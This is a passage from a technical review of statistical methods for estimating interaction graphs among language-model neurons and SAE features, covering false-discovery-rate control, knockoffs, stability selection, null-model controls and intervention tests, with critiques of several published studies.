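Even a valid FDR guarantee only limits the proportion of false edges averaged over many possible samples, so a single graph can exceed that limit. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to biological data in which every null hypothesis was true. More than 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. In a few of the others, the procedure reported as many as 20% of the measurements as findings, and in metabolite data sometimes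 about 85%. Benjamini–Yekutieli failed less often and less severely, but it also missed more true effects. When units are strongly correlated, even a long list of edges may therefore contain no real ones.

Some procedures fail to control even the average proportion of false discoveries, the FDR. In *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems*, Kim and van de Wiel (2008) simulated data with network-like correlations and found that SAM and the q-value, two methods popular in microarray studies, did not adequately control it.

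### Why lasso edges have no p-values

These corrections all need p-values, which the lasso methods don't produce. An ordinary regression coefficient varies roughly normally around its true value from sample to sample, so its distance from zero in standard errors gives a p-value. The lasso shrinks coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, so their distribution is far from normal. Liu (2013), in *Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation with False Discovery Rate Control*, adds that the precise relationship between the penalty λ and the number of false edges is unclear, so a researcher can't simply choose λ to reach a target FDR.

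If a researcher refits the selected edges without a penalty and computes ordinary p-values, those p-values will be too small, because the researcher chose the edges that looked strong in the same data. For example, if a unit is unrelated to all 767 others and the researcher tests only its strongest correlation, the ordinary p-value will be below 0.001 more than half the time.

A simple remedy is to select edges on one half of the documents and test them on the other half, though this leaves fewer tokens for each step. Other methods use all the data and adjust the p-values for the selection. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) points out that these methods rely on a Gaussian model of the response, and that the hypothesis depends on which variables the first step selected. For a graph, a small p-value would then mean that two units are related given the other selected units,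 which is weaker than being related given every other unit in the graph.

### Debiased estimates and Liu's procedure

Another approach is to estimate the bias that the penalty causes and remove it. For the graphical lasso, the corrected matrix is

T = 2Θ̂ − Θ̂SΘ̂,

where Θ̂ is the penalised estimate and S is the sample covariance matrix. For two standardised units with a correlation of 0.5, the true off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix is −0.67. With λ = 0.2 the graphical lasso gives −0.33, and the correction brings this to −0.59. The remaining error shrinks quickly as λ gets smaller.

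In large samples, each entry of T is approximately normal around the true value, so we can compute a p-value and a confidence interval for it. *Confidence intervals for high-dimensional inverse covariance estimation* (2014) illustrates this with simulations of a 100-variable chain, using 500 samples. *Honest confidence regions and optimality in high-dimensional precision matrix estimation* (2015) develops a similar correction for the nodewise lasso. The intervals also give an upper limit on an edge's strength, which a penalised estimate does not.

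Liu's procedure applies the same idea to a whole graph:

1. Regress each unit on all the others with the lasso, and keep the prediction errors.
2. For each pair, average the product of the two units' errors and add a correction for shrinkage.
3. Standardise the result, so that it is approximately standard normal for a pair without an edge.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the expected number of false edges, divided by the number of edges found, is at most the target FDR.

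With 768 units and a threshold of 4, we would expect about 19 false edges among the 294,528 pairs. If 400 pairs passed, the estimated FDR would be 4.7%.

Liu notes that these test statistics do not meet the conditions for Benjamini–Hochberg, and separately proves that in large samples the procedure controls both the average share of false edges and the actual share. Controlling the actual share addresses the problem that Kanduri and colleagues describe. But the proof assumes Gaussian data, independent samples and a sparse graph. Each unit's number of neighbours must be small compared with √n / log p, which is about 31 for 24,576 features and 100,000 tokens. The diagonal entries of Θ must also stay bounded, and near-duplicate features make them very large.

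### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. To find the neighbours of a unit B, a researcher creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every other unit. The copies have the same correlations with each other, and with the other originals, as the real units do, but they contain no information about B beyond what is in the originals.

The researcher then regresses B on the originals and the copies together and computes, for each unit,

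W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.

If a unit is not a neighbour of B, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W ≤ −t therefore estimates the number of false neighbours with W ≥ t. The researcher uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Candès and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR for any number of units and any form of relation with B, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the other units. They consider this assumption more realistic when unlabelled data are plentiful, as they are for a language model, but nobody knows the exact joint distribution of thousands of SAE features.

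Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M to select features related to a label rather than edges between features. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. A stable covariance estimate required more samples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. The method selected 129 of them at a target FDR of 10%. The knockoff copies came from a Gaussian approximation to the activations, so control of the FDR at 10% depends on how well that approximation fits.

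The results don't support Enkhbayar's further conclusions that the other 383 features carry no relevant signal and that those with strongly negative W are misleading. A related feature can miss the threshold for lack of data, and an unrelated feature has a negative W about half the time.

Applying knockoffs to each unit in turn would give a graph, but controlling the FDR of every neighbourhood does not control the FDR of the graph. If 768 units are all unrelated and each neighbourhood has a 10% chance of containing false edges, about 77 neighbourhoods will contain some, and every edge in the graph merged by the OR rule will be false. A target of q/p for each neighbourhood would control the graph's FDR, but Li and Maathuis (2019) show in *GGM knockoff filter* that knockoffs would then never select an edge, because the estimated share of false neighbours can't fall below 1/(p − 1), which is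 above q/p.

Li and Maathuis instead choose the thresholds for all the units jointly, which controls the FDR of the whole graph at any sample size the method allows. Their method assumes Gaussian data and, in its standard form, needs at least twice as many independent samples as features, or 262,144 tokens for 131,072 features. *False Discovery Rate Control for Gaussian Graphical Models via Neighborhood Screening* (Koka, Machkour and Muma, 2024) presents another neighbourhood-based method that guarantees FDR control for the whole graph, and it requires no tuning.

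Near-duplicates weaken knockoffs too. In the simplest construction, which Enkhbayar used, each copy's correlation with its original is at least 1 − 2e, where e is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If just two features have a correlation of 0.99, e is at most 0.01 and every copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The regression can then barely distinguish the originals from the copies, so it finds few true edges. A more elaborate construction can confine the problem to the near-duplicate features.

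### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run the lasso on many random halves of the data and keep the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If there are M possible edges and each run selects s of them on average, the expected number of false edges is at most

s² / ((2π − 1) M), for π above one half.

With 294,528 pairs, 500 edges per run and π = 0.9, the bound is about one false edge. It assumes independent samples and a selection method that is no worse than guessing. It also assumes that the false edges are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their examples.

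Exchangeability fails when the lasso makes systematic errors. The penalty caused the false edge that the graphical lasso drew between the ends of a chain, so that edge would appear in nearly every half of a large sample. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the exchangeability assumption. It splits the data into complementary halves and bounds the number of reported edges that the lasso rarely selects. The bound does not cover false edges that the lasso selects almost every time.

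Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso corrects some of these errors by giving each candidate a random penalty in each run. They prove that it can find the right variables even when irrepresentability fails. But the proof requires a condition on the eigenvalues of small groups of variables, which near-duplicates would violate.

An unstable edge isn't necessarily false either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used interventions to extract circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Repeated runs selected different edges, but the resulting circuits were functionally interchangeable. Keeping only the edges found in most runs identifies stable structure but may leave out connections the model can use.

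### A nodewise lasso graph of Gemma 2 27B

A preliminary study combined several of these techniques on an SAE with 131,072 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Its author ran the model on random sequences of web text and then:

1. tested the correlations between features with Benjamini–Hochberg and kept the strongest candidates for each feature
2. ran the nodewise lasso on those candidates, with a separately tuned penalty for each feature, and merged the results with the AND rule
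3. repeated the process on 30 random samples
4. ran one control for each sample, after shuffling every feature's values separately.

The edges in the shuffled runs show how many to expect by chance.

| Runs in which an edge appeared (at least) | Edges in the real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
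| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

With a target of 10%, the author kept the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice. The 302 edges found in every run connected 227 features. One group contained 98 of these features, and several smaller groups had clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". Most of the smallest groups seemed to consist of duplicates of a single feature. Edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the two features' directions.

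The shuffled runs reveal a problem with the first step, because they averaged about 6,600 edges each even though shuffled features are unrelated. When no true relations exist, a valid Benjamini–Hochberg test at 10% should return no edges at least 90% of the time. If the shuffled data went through the same screening, the p-values must be far too small.

Sparse features could explain this, because the screening used Fisher's transformation, which suits roughly Gaussian data. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on one token in a sample of 10,000. They have a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on the same token, and if they do, their sample correlation is exactly 1 and the p-value is zero. Only the shuffled control revealed the false edges.

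The counts also show that false edges are not exchangeable here. If 6,600 false edges per run fell at random among 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would appear in more than one of the 30 runs. The study found 1,981, so some pairs must be much more prone to chance edges than others. Even if false edges were exchangeable, stability selection's bound would not cover the 57,047 retained edges, because it requires edges to appear in more than half of the runs and these had to appear in only two. Their estimated FDR of 3.5% therefore depends entirely on the shuffled control.

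### The hypothesis that the shuffle tests

Shuffling each feature separately destroys every relation between features, direct or indirect, so the control estimates how many edges would appear if the features were unrelated. The nodewise lasso, however, is meant to find features that are still related given the others. An edge between two features that are related only indirectly is therefore false, but the control doesn't count such edges because shuffling removes the indirect relations that produce them.

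In the earlier ReLU example, two neurons had a partial correlation of 0.69 even though they were independent given a driver that was in the graph. With enough tokens and a moderate penalty, the lasso would select that edge in all 30 real samples and almost never in the shuffled ones, so its estimated FDR would be zero. The same is true of edges caused by unrecorded drivers or by a failure of irrepresentability. The 3.5% estimate is reasonable for the share of edges between unrelated features, but the share that are false as conditional edges could be much higher.

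Screening on correlation also misses real edges, because it discards any pair whose dependence appears only after conditioning, such as the earlier pair with a correlation of zero and a partial correlation of −0.71. Candès and colleagues warn that p-values for plain correlation are in general invalid for testing conditional independence. Screening also limits which features the lasso can condition on. If a feature has many near-duplicates, they could fill its list of candidates and leave out a common driver.

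Resampling can't correct a bias in the corpus, because all 30 samples came from the same collection of web text. The edge between the two chemistry features in the earlier example would be stable across large samples, even though it comes only from the mixture of subjects.

The author concedes several of these points. The write-up says that the method refines the correlation structure but doesn't find a true precision graph, because SAE activations are not Gaussian. It limits "stable" to resampling of the same dataset and notes that this doesn't show whether the features are faithful to the model. It also mentions the single shuffle per sample and the number of settings that still need tuning. It doesn't mention the mismatch between the shuffle and the hypothesis, which affects the interpretation of the table most.

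### Controls that fit the question

Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled gene data differently for two tests. To test whether the lasso could find genes related to vitamin production, they reordered the samples for 4,082 of 4,088 genes, using the same permutation for each. This kept the relations among the shuffled genes but broke their link to vitamin production. To test a graph of genes, they shuffled each gene separately, so the true graph had no edges.

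The separate shuffle suits a co-activation graph. Gusnanto, Widodo and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate the FDR at each level of correlation in *False discovery rate control for sparse correlation matrix*. They note that it reproduces the null distribution for a single pair, but not the dependence among pairs that shared genes or hidden structure can create.

The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues is better suited to a conditional edge between A and B. The researcher draws new values of A from its distribution given every unit except B, recomputes the strength of the edge, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of results at least as strong as the original. In the earlier example, where D drives both A and B, fully shuffling A reduces its correlation with B from 0.5 to about zero, so the original correlation looks highly significant. If the researcher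 keeps D fixed and redraws only A's own noise, the correlation stays near 0.5, and the researcher correctly finds no evidence of an edge.

This test takes a lot of computation for a large graph. To report 57,047 edges at an FDR of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg would need p-values below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which requires roughly 1.5 million draws for each of 8.6 billion pairs. The test is more practical for a short list of edges chosen on separate data. Knockoffs test the same hypothesis with one set of copies per unit, so they suit larger graphs. Both methods depend on a good model of the activations, and neither can detect an edge from a unit that the others determine exactly, because every new draw would equal the original.

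Autocorrelation needs its own control, because shuffling tokens removes it and so underestimates the size of chance correlations. With 1,024 tokens and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.8 in both units, the shuffled data would put the 5% cut-off at a correlation of about 0.06, but two unrelated units would exceed it about 36% of the time. Repeating the study on new documents helps, since a chance correlation is unlikely to recur, but resampling the same documents does not.

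A researcher can preserve each unit's persistence from token to token by shifting one unit's whole series along the text, or by pairing unit A's activations in one document with unit B's in another. Pairing tokens at the same position in the two documents also preserves position effects, such as a spike on the first token. Pairing only documents on the same subject preserves differences between subjects as well.

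| How to make the control | What the control preserves | What an edge that beats it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each unit's tokens separately | each unit's own distribution | a relation of some kind, if tokens are independent |
| Shift one unit's series along the text | also each unit's persistence | a relation too strong to come from persistence alone |
| Pair A and B from different documents, by position | persistence and position effects | a relation beyond shared position |
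| Redraw A given every unit except B | A's relations to all the other units | a relation given the other units |

Neuroscientists also tailor null distributions to their question. *The significance of neural inter-frequency power correlations* simulates the correlations expected under the null hypothesis, then applies a procedure by Cai and Liu that controls the false discovery rate under many forms of dependence between tests.

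For a conditional graph of language model features, a researcher could combine the last two rows of the table by regressing A on every unit except B, swapping the prediction errors between documents at matching positions, and adding them back to the predicted values. If the regression captures A's relations to the other units, this control preserves those relations, along with the persistence and position effects in the prediction errors. The new data can then go through the same screening and lasso as the original, so that the control also includes any errors those steps introduce.

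## Do the estimated edges reflect what the model has learned to compute?

An edge can be statistically significant without reflecting anything the model learned in training. Dependence within the text can produce edges, and so can the architecture, which sends the same vector to every unit in a layer. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need a baseline that uses the same text and architecture but not the learned weights.

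### A dead salmon and an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the standard methods of the time. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

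The paper did something similar with BERT, an older language model, after setting all its weights to random values. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), but these correlations were not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

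Probes are a harder case. A probe trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing. This is a real statistical relation, since random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, but the model did not learn it. The paper therefore proposes comparing a result with randomised networks instead of with guessing:

1. Run the whole analysis on the trained model and record a summary score, such as the probe's accuracy.
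2. Run the same analysis on B copies of the model with random weights.
3. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The paper used 100 random copies of BERT to test probes that predicted sentiment. Probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, those on the trained model did significantly better only in the middle layers.

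Another test used probes to predict the locations of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The paper kept the learned token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

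Researchers had already used this kind of control to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes tests in which many methods produced nearly identical maps after all the network's weights were reinitialised.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four apply to neuron graphs:

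- Estimation error is variation between samples, seeds or settings, or a missing correction for multiple tests. A graph from too few tokens has this problem.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly, as when a researcher fits a sparse graph to units that share one unrecorded driver.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. A chain and a common driver can have the same precision matrix, for example.
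- A mismatch between estimand and claim occurs when a study measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another, such as measuring correlation and reporting interaction.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental of these problems, because more data and better error bars do not solve it. Randomised networks mainly help with the mismatch between the quantity being estimated and the claim made about it.

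### What a random network can rule out

Even random weights produce correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons in one layer have independent random input weights, and the layer's input varies equally along k directions. Before the nonlinearity, their correlation is zero on average across random draws of the weights, but its typical size is 1/√k. If the text makes the input vary along only 20 directions, the typical size is about 0.22, and using more tokens will not reduce it. These correlations would look highly significant in a test that shuffles each neuron's values, but comparison with a random network would show that they can arise without training.

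A reinitialised network can serve as a control for summaries of a graph, such as the number of strong edges, but not for individual edges. Its 50th neuron does not correspond to the 50th neuron of the trained network, so there is no matching edge to compare.

An edge can also exceed a random-network baseline without being an interaction. Massive activations on the first token develop during training, so the correlations they cause would probably pass this test. A researcher who suspects a particular artefact needs a control that preserves it. For a graph of hidden-state coordinates, randomly rotating the residual stream would test whether the hubs depend on the choice of axes.

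### Attention heads as brain regions

Li and colleagues included a random network in *Transformer Connectomics*, which graphs attention heads by correlating the lengths of the vectors the heads write. Their main measure, partial functional connectivity, first removes the linear effect of one shared variable, the length of the residual-stream vector. Their formula appears to take this length at the start of the network, before any head has written to the stream.

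Removing the length of the stream controls for only one number, which is much weaker than conditioning on all the other heads. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 coordinates, and conditioning would hold 142 other heads fixed for each pair. Suppose two heads have a correlation of 0.5 because of a shared driver D, as in the earlier example. If D has a correlation of 0.3 with the length of the stream, removing the length lowers their correlation only to 0.48. If D is unrelated to the length, their correlation stays at 0.5.

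Li and colleagues then group the heads into communities by applying the Louvain algorithm to the positive correlations only. The algorithm looks for groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than their overall connectedness would predict. Li and colleagues describe four null models, each with 10,000 random versions.

| How they make the null model | What it preserves | What it can test |
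|---|---|---|
| Randomise the phases of each head's activity over the text | each head's persistence from token to token | whether heads are correlated beyond chance |
| Rewire the correlation graph | each head's number of edges | whether the graph has real communities |
| Permute the heads within each layer and recompute the weight edges | the layer of every head | whether the weight edges depend on the particular heads |
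| Shuffle the known roles of heads | the communities | whether the communities match the roles |

None of these null models replaces the trained weights with random ones. Li and colleagues added that control separately for GPT-2 Small, using one reinitialised copy of the model.

### Heads that share weights

Li and colleagues first tested whether the graph recovers a known part of the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Llama has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each group of four heads shares one set of key and value weights. Before collecting the data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have more similar activity than heads in different groups.

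On about 50,000 tokens, the average absolute correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads were in the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling the heads within layers. Both differences were far larger than those in the shuffled data.

These results show that activity correlations detect shared weights. Li and colleagues consider this a non-trivial test because each head has its own query and output weights, so the outputs within a group could have differed. But the result does not require training. Heads in an untrained model attend almost evenly to earlier tokens, so four heads with the same value weights would average nearly the same values, and the lengths of their outputs would tend to rise and fall together. Li and colleagues report no control with random weights for Llama. The edges in this comparison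 also join heads in the same layer, so they cannot be direct interactions.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had used interventions to identify 26 attention heads that carry it out, and sorted them into seven roles. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 100,000 tokens of general text, found communities without using the roles, and then compared the communities with the roles.

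They scored the match with normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the communities are independent of the roles and 1 when the two groupings are identical. They also reported purity, the share of the 26 heads that are in the main community for their role. Purity alone can be misleading because putting every head in one community would give a perfect score.

| Grouping of the 26 heads | NMI | Purity |
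|---|---|---|
| Communities from plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Communities from partial correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Communities in the random-weight network | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average after shuffling the roles | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The match is partial but better than chance, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006 from shuffling the roles. With only one random network, the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* could not give a p-value below 0.5. An NMI of 0.17 is a fairer baseline than 0.05, because small samples with several communities produce some agreement by chance.

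Neither control accounts for depth. Heads in the same layer have strongly correlated activity in these models, so communities will tend to group heads by layer. Roles in the circuit also vary by layer. Counting from layer 0, the heads that detect repeated names or attend to the previous token are in layers 0 to 4, while the heads that write the answer, their backups and the heads that oppose them are in layers 9 to 11.

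Grouping heads by depth alone matches the roles better than the communities do. Dividing GPT-2's 12 layers into three equal blocks, without recording any activations, gives an NMI of 0.57 and a purity of 0.88 with the same seven roles. The communities may still contain information beyond depth, but these scores do not show that they do. A better test would compare the communities with groupings by layer, or shuffle roles only among heads at similar depths.

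The random network had almost no community structure. Its modularity, which measures how strongly a network divides into communities, was 0.008, compared with 0.176 in the trained model. Training therefore creates the large-scale pattern in GPT-2's graph, even if that pattern does not show the circuit.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. The two graphs differed considerably, and they attribute this mainly to training. However, the models' architectures also differ in how they encode token position. Comparing several training runs of the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the random starting weights.

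### Weight edges and activity edges

If activity edges matched the connections between heads, pairs with strong weight connections should also have strongly correlated activity. Across all pairs in different layers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, similar to −0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.00 in Pythia. In Llama, one measure therefore explains about 0.6% of the variance in the other. The correlation in Llama was strongest in the earliest third of the layers (0.173) and almost absent in the last third (0.011).

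This comparison leaves out pairs of neurons in the same layer, which have strongly correlated activity but no possible direct connection. Including those pairs with a weight of zero would probably weaken the relation further.

Li and colleagues point out that weights measure potential communication, which the model may not use on a given text. The near-zero result therefore doesn't prove that the activity edges are false, but the weights provide almost no support for reading those edges as direct connections.

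### Tests on networks with known wiring

Neuroscientists have tested these methods on simulated networks, where they know every connection. For brain imaging, Smith and colleagues ran 28 simulations, each with 50 artificial subjects, in *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011). *Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Independence Graphs Improves Functional Connectivity Estimates*, which reuses the data, reports that the networks had 5 to 50 nodes, with 50 to 10,000 samples per node.

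Partial correlation, penalised inverse covariance and several Bayesian network methods detected true connections well when the data were good. The direction of a connection was harder to recover, and methods based on time lags did very poorly. These results are evidence for conditional methods, at least in small networks where each node has its own source of variation.

The most damaging problem was a poor choice of nodes. If a researcher draws the boundaries of brain regions in the wrong place, each recorded signal mixes the activity of several true regions. Suppose two true regions have independent activity, A and B, with equal variance, and the recorded signals are 0.8A + 0.2B and 0.2A + 0.8B. The recorded signals have a correlation of 0.47, and controlling for other regions will not remove it. Units in language models may have the same problem, since hidden-state coordinates mix many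 signals and an SAE can split one concept among several features.

Real brain scans suggest that noise also matters. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* found that unpenalised partial correlations matched individuals' anatomical connections slightly better than plain correlations did, but only after the researchers kept the same share of edges as in the anatomy, about 9% on average.

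To study false connections in a harder case, Das and Fiete simulated neurons arranged in a ring, each with the same pattern of connections, and varied the strength of those connections. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), strong connections made the network generate its own patterns of activity. Many different methods then reported false connections. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* similarly found that unobserved activity caused worse errors when neurons were more strongly coupled.

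Transformers lack such loops within a single token's pass through the layers, but a mismatch between the statistical model and the network can still create false edges, as in the earlier ReLU example.

Das and Fiete proposed disturbing the network. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes suppressing activity with a simple input and recording the neurons shortly afterwards, without controlling each neuron separately. Given enough of these recordings, simple correlations could recover the wiring much better than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity. Interpretability researchers can go further, because they can change any single unit while holding the others at their original values.

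### How to test one edge

Suppose A is a neuron in an early layer and B is a neuron in a later one. A direct test of the edge from A to B has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record every activation.
2. Choose a replacement for A's activation, such as its average or its value on a different text.
3. Recompute B's input with A's contribution replaced and every other contribution kept at its recorded value.
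4. Measure the change in B.

Keeping the other contributions fixed blocks the routes from A to B that pass through other units. If u_A is the vector that A writes along and w_B is B's input weight vector, the change in B's pre-activation is

(w_B · u_A)(a′ − a) / Z,

where a and a′ are A's old and new activations and Z is the normalisation factor, also held fixed. The first term is the virtual weight from A to B, so the direct effect is the virtual weight multiplied by how much A changed.

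If the researcher lets the units between A and B respond, the experiment measures the total effect. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 1 directly, but also activates a unit that lowers B by 0.8. The direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0.2. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures effects between attention heads without freezing other components, and states that its scores do not establish direct communication between two heads.

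Many studies measure the effect of an edge on the model's output instead of on B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this method, called path patching, and an algorithm, ACDC, that automates it. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit for the chosen task.

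### Sparse dependence between neurons

Two studies from 2026 used interventions to test whether neurons depend on only a few earlier units. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, examined every MLP neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They treated each coordinate of the attention layers' combined output, before the output matrix, as a unit alongside the neurons. For each possible input s to a neuron i, they computed

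relevance = (w_i · u_s)² × variance of s's normalised activation.

An input scores highly if its activation varies a lot and it writes in a direction that the neuron reads. The highest-scoring inputs were kept and the others replaced with their averages, to test whether the neuron's pre-activation stayed about the same on new text. With only the top 5% of inputs kept, the altered pre-activation still distinguished tokens where the neuron was active from those where it was inactive, with a score above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 is chance). Keeping a random 25% of the inputs gave only about 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

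They then applied the restrictions to all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could build up. Perplexity barely changed at moderate levels of sparsity. The advantage over keeping the most variable units disappeared when they kept between 10% and 5% of the inputs for GPT-2 Small and Medium, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen.

These dependencies are sparse relative to the full network but not in absolute terms. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 43,008 possible inputs from earlier neurons and attention layers, so 5% is about 2,150. That is far more than the handful of neighbours that sparse precision estimators handle well, although many of those inputs will be inactive on any one token. Knittel and Pfister also note that the test shows only that the selected inputs are sufficient, not that each one is necessary.

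*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found sparser structure by looking at one task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the others with their average activations preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

The paper then estimated edges among the top 1,000 neurons with gradients, which measure how a small change in one unit affects another. About 100,000 edges preserved over 80% of the preference, and edges measuring direct effects did better than those measuring total effects. As the paper describes it, the test replaces a neuron once all its incoming or all its outgoing edges are gone. The test therefore evaluates the edges as a way of selecting neurons, as the hub ablations did, rather than individually.

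### Reasons to estimate edges from observation

Researchers can intervene on any unit, but one reason to estimate edges from recorded activity instead is that it takes less computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Measuring the total effect of each one on all later neurons would take 458,752 altered runs per text, whereas a correlation graph needs one ordinary run per text. Li and colleagues' analysis of Llama's 1,024 heads took about 15 minutes on one GPU.

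Gradients reduce the computation needed to estimate the effects of interventions. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching approximates the effect of every component on a chosen output with two forward passes and one backward pass. But the approximation is linear, and estimating effects on every neuron instead of one output would take many more backward passes.

The argument that correlations take less compute is weakest for direct edges between MLP neurons. Knittel and Pfister's relevance score needs only the weights and one variance per unit, so it takes about as little compute as a correlation and measures something closer to an interaction. In several GPT-2 models, selecting inputs by the weights alone worked almost as well as using the score.

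A better reason to use a correlation graph is that it covers all the recorded units on general text, whereas an intervention measures the effect of a particular replacement value on particular prompts.

That makes the graph most useful for generating hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its framework because the work isn't meant to test claims. But the graph still has to generate better hypotheses than the alternatives. If 1% of all pairs have a causal connection and 10% of the pairs in a graph do, a researcher who wants to find 100 connections needs to test about 1,000 pairs from the graph, instead of 10,000 chosen at random. The graph should also be compared with pairs chosen by their weights, which are just as easy to list.

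Few studies report such a rate. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri came close by finding that strongly correlated pairs influenced each other more than random pairs did. Li and colleagues have so far tested whether their graph recovers known structure, and leave the discovery of new circuits to future work.

### When redundancy misleads an intervention

Interventions can also lead to wrong conclusions. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1. When X is 1, setting only one of the units to 0 does not change Y, because the other is still 1. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both would change Y.

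The reverse intervention gives a different result. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes Y immediately. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this difference. Noising starts from the original input and replaces a unit's activation with its value on an altered input. Denoising starts from the altered input and restores the original value. They prove that

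noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how much the unit's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the example, A has a noising effect of 0, a denoising effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. If Y instead required both A and B to be 1, A would have a noising effect of 1, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. Each method therefore misses some units that the other finds.

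Both errors occur in the GPT-2 circuit that identifies indirect objects. Its backup heads have low noising scores because they take over only when the main heads stop working. The heads that detect repeated names have denoising scores near zero because their effect depends on other heads also being active. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name by less than ablating only the circuit's 26 heads did.

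The choice of prompts affects how much the two methods disagree. When the original and altered prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For one version of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was 0.15.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction disappears when the later computation is linear. A direct test of the edge from neuron A to neuron B meets this condition if the researcher measures B's pre-activation and holds the normalisation fixed, so other units cannot hide A's effect on B. Redundancy is again a problem when testing whether that edge matters to the model's output.

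To answer that question, a researcher may have to ablate possible substitutes together. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads ablated at once, from 325 pairs to 2,600 triples for a set of 26 heads. Co-activation edges might help researchers choose which combinations to test, because units that copy the same input are strongly correlated.

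## Would the edges support an audit claim about safety-relevant features?

An auditor usually cares more about a few features than about the whole graph. A feature is safety-relevant if it seems to represent something that matters to safety, such as deception or refusal. The table lists four claims an auditor might make about such features, and none of their estimands is a correlation.

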